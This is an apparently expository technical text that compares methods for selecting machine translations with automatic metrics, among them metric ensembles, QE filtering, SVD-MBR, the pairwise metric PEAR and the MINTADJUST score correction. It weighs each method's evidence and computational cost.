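Kovacs and colleagues combine several metrics when selecting a translation. They rank all the candidates under each metric, using MBR decoding if the metric needs a reference and its plain score if it is a QE metric. The candidate with the best average rank becomes the output. Ranks can be averaged even though the metrics use different scales and, unlike the others, MetricX gives better translations lower scores.

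In this invented example, higher is better for metrics 1 and 2, and lower is better for metric 3. Ranks are in brackets.

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 (1) | 70 (3) | 3.1 (3) | 2.33 |
| B | 0.80 (2) | 74 (1) | 1.9 (2) | 1.67 |
| C | 0.78 (3) | 72 (2) | 1.5 (1) | 2.00 |

B wins, although two of the three metrics rank another candidate higher. Metric 1 scores A far above the rest, but that counts only as one first place, so a single large scoring error can't decide the outcome.

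Human raters judged translations chosen by an ensemble of metrics significantly better than those from greedy decoding. No single metric achieved this in any language pair. As before, the ratings cover only one translation model.

The normal model used earlier shows when an ensemble should help. Suppose *K* metrics each have a correlation of *r* with quality, and any two of them have errors that correlate at *c*. The average of their standardised scores, which should behave much like the average rank, then has this correlation with quality:

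$$r_K = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{1}{r^2}-1\right)\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right)}}$$

The table gives the resulting gain in quality, in standard deviations, from choosing among 100 candidates with *r* = 0.5.

| Correlation between errors | One metric | Three metrics | Eight metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.35 |

An ensemble of three metrics with fairly independent errors does better than an ensemble of eight that mostly make the same errors. Adding a third metric related to COMET to an ensemble that already has two would therefore help less than adding a metric trained on different data.

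An ensemble can even increase the effect of a shared bias. In the earlier example, selecting from 100 candidates with a metric that scored flawed candidates one standard deviation too high produced a flawed choice 32% of the time. With an ensemble of three metrics, each with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, that chance falls to about 12% if only one metric overrates the flaw. It rises to about 39% if all three do, because averaging removes some of the random error but none of the shared bias.

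Ensembles also make automatic evaluation harder. A metric used in the ensemble is no longer off-target, so an ensemble of all the good metrics leaves none to check the result. Kovacs and colleagues needed human raters to show that their ensemble worked.

### Filtering with a QE metric first

A second way to combine metrics is to remove the low-scoring candidates with a QE metric and then choose from the rest with MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues tested this hybrid alongside rank-averaging.

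The two steps can correct each other's mistakes. A QE metric compares each candidate with the source, so it can penalize an invented claim that MBR decoding would favor because most of the samples share it. MBR decoding can in turn reject an odd candidate that the QE metric scores too highly, such as garbled text in the wrong language, which resembles few of the other samples unless the model often produces it.

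Filtering also selects less strongly on the QE metric than reranking does. In the normal model, the best of 128 candidates has an expected QE score 2.59 standard deviations above average, whereas the top quarter averages 1.27. Flawed candidates with inflated scores are less overrepresented in the top quarter than in first place. This protection is limited because a candidate that the QE filter wrongly removes can't return, and one that both metrics score too highly passes both steps.

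The method can also save a lot of computation. MBR decoding with 128 candidates that double as pseudo-references takes 16,384 metric calls. If the filter keeps 32 candidates and only those serve as pseudo-references, decoding takes 128 QE calls and 1,024 MBR calls. Keeping all 128 samples as pseudo-references raises the number of MBR calls to 4,096 but reduces sampling noise.

Competition results are weak evidence of how much the filter itself contributes, because Algharb and Laniqo both combined QE with MBR decoding but performed very differently.

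### Averaging retrained copies of one metric

Kamigaito and colleagues kept the metric's design and training data the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Copies trained from different seeds make somewhat different mistakes. If Θ is the set of copies, the method chooses

$$h = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|R|\,|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta}\sum_{r \in R} u_\theta(h, r)$$

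The team trained eight copies of COMET on direct assessments from 2017 to 2020 and eight models for BERTScore. With 64 candidates and 64 pseudo-references, using eight copies instead of one raised the COMET score from 85.9 to 86.1 for English to German and from 87.5 to 87.6 for English to Russian. BERTScore rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points on two summarisation and two image-captioning datasets.

These gains are small for eight times the computation. When pseudo-references are scarce, adding more of them works better. One copy with eight pseudo-references scored higher than eight copies with four on five of the six datasets and tied on the sixth, using a quarter of the computation.

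These gains are weak evidence about overfitting because the same type of metric also evaluated the outputs. Copies trained on the same ratings probably share most of their systematic errors, as in the bottom row of the table for ensembles. Retraining should reduce only the part of a metric's error that depends on the seed.

### Removing noise from the score matrix

SVD-MBR, the correction by Soetedjo and colleagues, needs only one metric and no retraining. It modifies the matrix of scores before averaging each row, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to split a matrix into simple patterns ordered by size. The steps are these:

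1. Compute the usual matrix *M*, with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference.
2. Subtract the mean of the whole matrix from every entry and divide by the standard deviation of the whole matrix.
3. Split the result into patterns: *M* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>. Each pattern combines a score for every candidate with a weight for every pseudo-reference.
4. Keep the *k* largest patterns, with *k* between one and three, and rebuild the matrix from them.
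5. Average each row of the rebuilt matrix and output the candidate with the highest average.

The second step has no effect on ordinary MBR decoding, because it shifts and scales all the entries equally. Without this step, the largest pattern would mostly reflect the general level of the scores. Normalising each row separately would be a mistake, because every candidate would then have an average score of zero.

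The idea is that real differences between candidates show up against many pseudo-references, while noise is scattered. On English to German, the largest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in COMET's matrices and 48.4% of the variation in BLEU's.

A little algebra makes the method easier to understand. If *V*<sub>k</sub> holds the pseudo-reference weights of the *k* patterns kept, and **1** is a column of ones, the new row averages are

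$$\frac{1}{|R|}\,M V_k V_k^{\top}\mathbf{1} = M w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{|R|}\,V_k V_k^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

SVD-MBR is therefore ordinary MBR decoding with unequal weights for the pseudo-references. A pseudo-reference tends to get more weight if it ranks the candidates as most others do. The following scores already have a mean of zero, and the last column shows the result of keeping only one pattern.

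| Candidate | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Plain average | After SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.63 |

A wins the plain average because of one very high score, against the fourth pseudo-reference. SVD gives that pseudo-reference about a seventh of the weight of each of the others, so B wins instead.

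The method doesn't always suppress an outlier. If A scored 1.80 against the fourth pseudo-reference and C scored −0.60, the fourth column would vary enough to dominate the largest pattern. It would get more than three times the weight of any other column, and A would win easily. A single column is less likely to dominate with 256 pseudo-references than with four.

SVD keeps simple, widely shared patterns, so it does not remove a consistent bias, and neither does ordinary averaging. It also keeps mistakes that most of the pseudo-references contain, and giving more weight to the majority could even strengthen their effect.

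Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method in the same English-to-German experiment as before. The table shows how SVD-MBR changed the average standardised off-target score relative to ordinary MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references, with the change in the utility metric's own score in brackets. An asterisk marks a significant off-target gain.

| Utility metric | One pattern | Two patterns | Three patterns |
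|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.09 (−0.15) | −0.12 (−0.17) | −0.04 (−0.09) |
| chrF | −0.12 (−0.53) | +0.06* (+0.01) | +0.01 (+0.06) |
| BLEURT | +0.21* (−1.01) | +0.12* (−0.06) | +0.06 (−0.02) |
| COMET | +0.01 (−0.07) | +0.03 (+0.17) | 0.00 (+0.11) |
| BERTScore | +0.09* (−0.26) | +0.04* (−0.11) | +0.06* (−0.02) |

The largest gain came from using BLEURT as the utility metric and keeping one pattern. The BLEURT score lost about a seventh of its gain over the baseline, while all five off-target metrics rose. The rises were small, and only BLEU's (0.56 points) was individually significant. COMET rose by 0.11 points and chrF by 0.21. Keeping two patterns seems better, since all five off-target metrics then rose significantly, though by less than 0.2 points each, and the BLEURT score barely fell.

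With only four pseudo-references, none of the 15 combinations of utility metric and number of patterns significantly improved the off-target average, even though sampling noise is worst with so few. Four pseudo-references contain too little information to distinguish a common pattern from a chance one. SVD-MBR therefore still needs a large set of pseudo-references.

For "My water heater is set pretty low", MBR decoding with COMET chose a German sentence about a low water temperature, while SVD-MBR chose one that kept the word for "set". The second translation had a higher COMET score against the human reference (95.7, compared with 87.5), so the error probably came from the pseudo-references. With BLEU as the utility, SVD-MBR turned a question about fees or duties into one about "duties or duties". The BLEU score stayed at 14.5 while COMET fell from 94.1 to 59.4.

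The team did not run a human evaluation and argues that automatic metrics are enough to show reduced overfitting. The metrics do show that BLEURT's lead over the others shrank, but a gain that is clearest on BLEU is weak evidence that readers would prefer the new translations.

### Reading the source and comparing candidates directly

Ordinary MBR decoding rewards a candidate for resembling the other samples, including their mistakes. Several methods try to reduce this dependence.

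Source-based MBR decoding averages over different versions of the source sentence instead of different translations. The versions can be paraphrases, or translations of the model's samples back into the source language. A QE metric *q* scores each candidate against every version in the set *X*:

$$h = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x' \in X} q(x', h)$$

Scoring each candidate against several paraphrases of the source averages out errors that depend on the source's wording. It doesn't help if the metric is biased toward a property of the candidate itself, such as its length, because that bias recurs with every paraphrase. Back-translating samples to produce the paraphrases can also carry the samples' mistakes into them. With 16 versions of the source, scoring 128 candidates takes 2,048 metric calls.

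*PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts how much better one translation is than the other. It is trained on differences between human ratings of translations of the same source. An extra penalty trains it to reverse the sign of its prediction when the two translations are swapped.

In MBR decoding, this metric gives a candidate a high average if it rates the candidate above the other samples, whether or not the candidate resembles them. In the earlier example where 70 of 100 samples mistranslate "bank", a good pairwise metric would score a correct candidate above each of those 70. However, MBR decoding then loses some of its protection against strange candidates. If the metric's prediction were always the difference between two fixed scores, the pseudo-references would not affect the ranking, and the method would be equivalent to QE reranking.

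The developers also trained QE metrics that read one translation at a time, using the same data and encoders, so the effect of changing the input can be compared directly with that of increasing the size. The table gives the percentage accuracy at ordering translations of the same source, averaged over three language pairs.

| Input | 0.56 billion parameters | 3.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
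| One translation | 57.2 | 57.6 |
| Two translations | 57.9 | 58.1 |

Giving the smaller metric two translations at once improved it by 0.7 points, while making it six times larger improved it by 0.4. Both gains are modest. After further training on 2023 data, the small pairwise metric scored 59.0 when it combined both orders of each pair, compared with 58.0 for the 13-billion-parameter QE version of MetricX-24. The larger metric was better at ranking whole systems, but that matters less for decoding.

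For the decoding test, the developers took the 100 best translations from beam search for each passage. They compared three utility metrics of similar size. Higher scores are better in every column, including MetricX-24, whose scores are negative here.

| Utility metric | Language pair | XCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | English to German | 0.855 | 0.731 | −5.2 |
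| COMET-22 | English to German | 0.844 | 0.730 | −6.6 |
| BLEURT-20 | English to German | 0.842 | 0.728 | −6.3 |
| PEAR | English to Japanese | 0.810 | 0.685 | −6.4 |
| COMET-22 | English to Japanese | 0.798 | 0.684 | −7.8 |
| BLEURT-20 | English to Japanese | 0.796 | 0.683 | −6.9 |

PEAR's selections scored best on all three evaluating metrics, although the lead on CometKiwi-XL was tiny. Shared bias could explain part of this, because PEAR was also trained on WMT ratings. But PEAR seems less similar to other metrics than most. When the developers correlated score differences between pairs of translations, PEAR's correlation with the QE version of MetricX-24 was about 0.71 for English to German, 0.51 for English to Spanish and 0.26 for Japanese to Chinese. This dissimilarity would also make PEAR useful in an ensemble, provided its disagreements with other metrics are not simply mistakes.

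The test leaves the question of overfitting open, because it includes no human ratings, no greedy baseline and no PEAR scores for the selected outputs. Beam search also produces more similar candidates than sampling, so the metric may have had fewer strange ones to overrate. The developers say they did not train PEAR on artificial examples of known weaknesses, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source.

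The University of Amsterdam's UvA-MT entry at WMT26 used a contrastive reranker, which also compares candidates with each other. This approach is supported by the results described earlier, in which language models ranked translations better than CometKiwi and MetricX-24 did. However, those translations were not all sampled from a single model.

### What the selection methods cost

The next table compares the methods for 128 candidates that also serve as pseudo-references. The number of metric calls is only a rough guide, because the metrics differ in size and design.

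| Method | Metric calls per input | Error it can reduce | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with one metric | 16,384 | – | – |
| Rank-averaging, three metrics | 49,152 | Errors specific to one metric | Human ratings |
| QE filter to 32, then MBR | 1,152 | Errors that only one step makes | Complete systems, mixed results |
| Eight retrained copies | 131,072 | Errors that depend on the seed | Same type of metric |
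| SVD-MBR | 16,384 | Scattered noise across pseudo-references | Off-target metrics |
| PEAR | 8,128 | Rewards for common mistakes | Other learned metrics |

SVD adds almost no computation, because decomposing a matrix of this size requires less of it than a single call to a metric with half a billion parameters.

PEAR needs only half of the comparisons because the score of B against A is approximately the negative of the score of A against B. This shortcut changed the evaluation scores very little. However, PEAR processes each pair of translations together. COMET-22 encodes each text separately, so a program can encode 128 candidates once and reuse the encodings in all 16,384 comparisons. PEAR could therefore be slower despite making fewer comparisons.

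Rank-averaging is the safest choice where quality matters more than compute, since people have preferred its outputs. When compute is limited, a QE filter followed by MBR decoding with an unrelated metric seems the most sensible option, although it is supported more by reasoning than by direct evidence. The methods can also be combined. For example, SVD-MBR could clean each metric's matrix before an ensemble ranks the candidates, but the published tests don't cover that combination.

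None of these methods can detect an error that every metric involved ignores. Simple checks may work better for some of these errors. A language identification program would have caught the Chinese text among the Icelandic translations, and comparing the digits in the source and the translation would catch many wrong numbers.

### Correcting the evaluation

Pombal and colleagues tackle a different problem. They accept that a system used COMET to choose its outputs and try to estimate the COMET score it would deserve without that influence. Their method, MINTADJUST, works as follows:

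1. Collect translations from at least one system whose outputs the metric did not select.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
4. Score the systems under evaluation with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

If a selected translation scores 0.90 on COMET, but unselected translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 0.84, MINTADJUST would score the selected one at about 0.84 and treat the difference as inflation. The method requires no human ratings, because its model learns only how the metrics normally relate to each other.

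The team tested this on Tower-v2, the WMT24 system that used MBR decoding with COMET. They trained the prediction model, a random forest of 1,000 small decision trees, on Tower-v2's greedy translations. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, measure agreement with human judges about pairs of systems that include Tower-v2.

| Method | Against all systems | Against the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
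| Average of other metrics, scaled per system | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| Average of other metrics, scaled per translation | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| Metrics combined using human ratings | 0.8080 | 0.6506 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST's improvement over uncorrected COMET-22 was negligible when all systems were included and small when only the strongest were. The results varied widely between language pairs. MINTADJUST did better than COMET-22 for seven of the 11 pairs, including English to Japanese (0.602 against 0.548), and tied for two. For English to Ukrainian, it did much worse (0.715 against 0.814). Without that pair, the average gain would have been about 0.010 rather than 0.0001.

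The best of the other versions used only metrics that compare translations with a human reference, and was trained on all the other systems' translations. It raised the agreement to 0.866. But the team tried 18 combinations of metrics and training systems on the same test data, so this score is probably inflated by the winner's curse. A simple average of the same reference-based metrics, scaled per translation, reached 0.846, so most of the benefit may come from the choice of metrics.

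The correction has two weaknesses that more training data would not remove. If COMET is the only metric that detects a real improvement, MINTADJUST discards the improvement along with the inflation. If the other metrics share COMET's bias, their scores are inflated too, and the prediction stays too high. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and hope that a large and varied set of metrics will reduce it. Using only lexical metrics would avoid most of the shared bias, but doing so lowered agreement to between 0.60 and 0.65.

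### Held-out metrics and human evaluation

Competition organisers could also prevent the problem by dividing the metrics into two groups, one for developers to use in building their systems and one reserved for evaluation. Pombal and colleagues discuss this option but doubt that a clean division is possible, because metrics from different groups can still share biases. A metric with unusual training data would be more useful in the evaluation group than another metric related to COMET.

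Holding out a metric also gets harder once its developers publish it. Teams can use it to choose training data or tune their systems, and the organisers may never find out. Organisers would need to keep the metric private or replace it regularly.

Automatic metrics should be adequate for finding large failures, such as empty outputs, and for comparing systems that no metric has influenced when the difference between them is large. Human ratings are needed when one system used a metric for selection and its competitor didn't, because only the first system's scores are inflated. They are also needed when learned and lexical metrics disagree about whether the outputs improved, or when the systems are so good that metrics rank them unreliably. Even MINTADJUST reached an agreement of only 0.68 for the strongest competitors.

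A remedy that lowers the utility metric's score and raises the others reduces their disagreement, but it may do so by moving the choice towards errors that the other metrics share. The tests described here leave that possibility open, except for those of the ensembles. Pombal and colleagues say the main obstacle is a lack of datasets that combine metric-selected outputs with human judgements. Each new set of ratings would help to test several remedies at once if the raters judged every method's choice from the same candidates.
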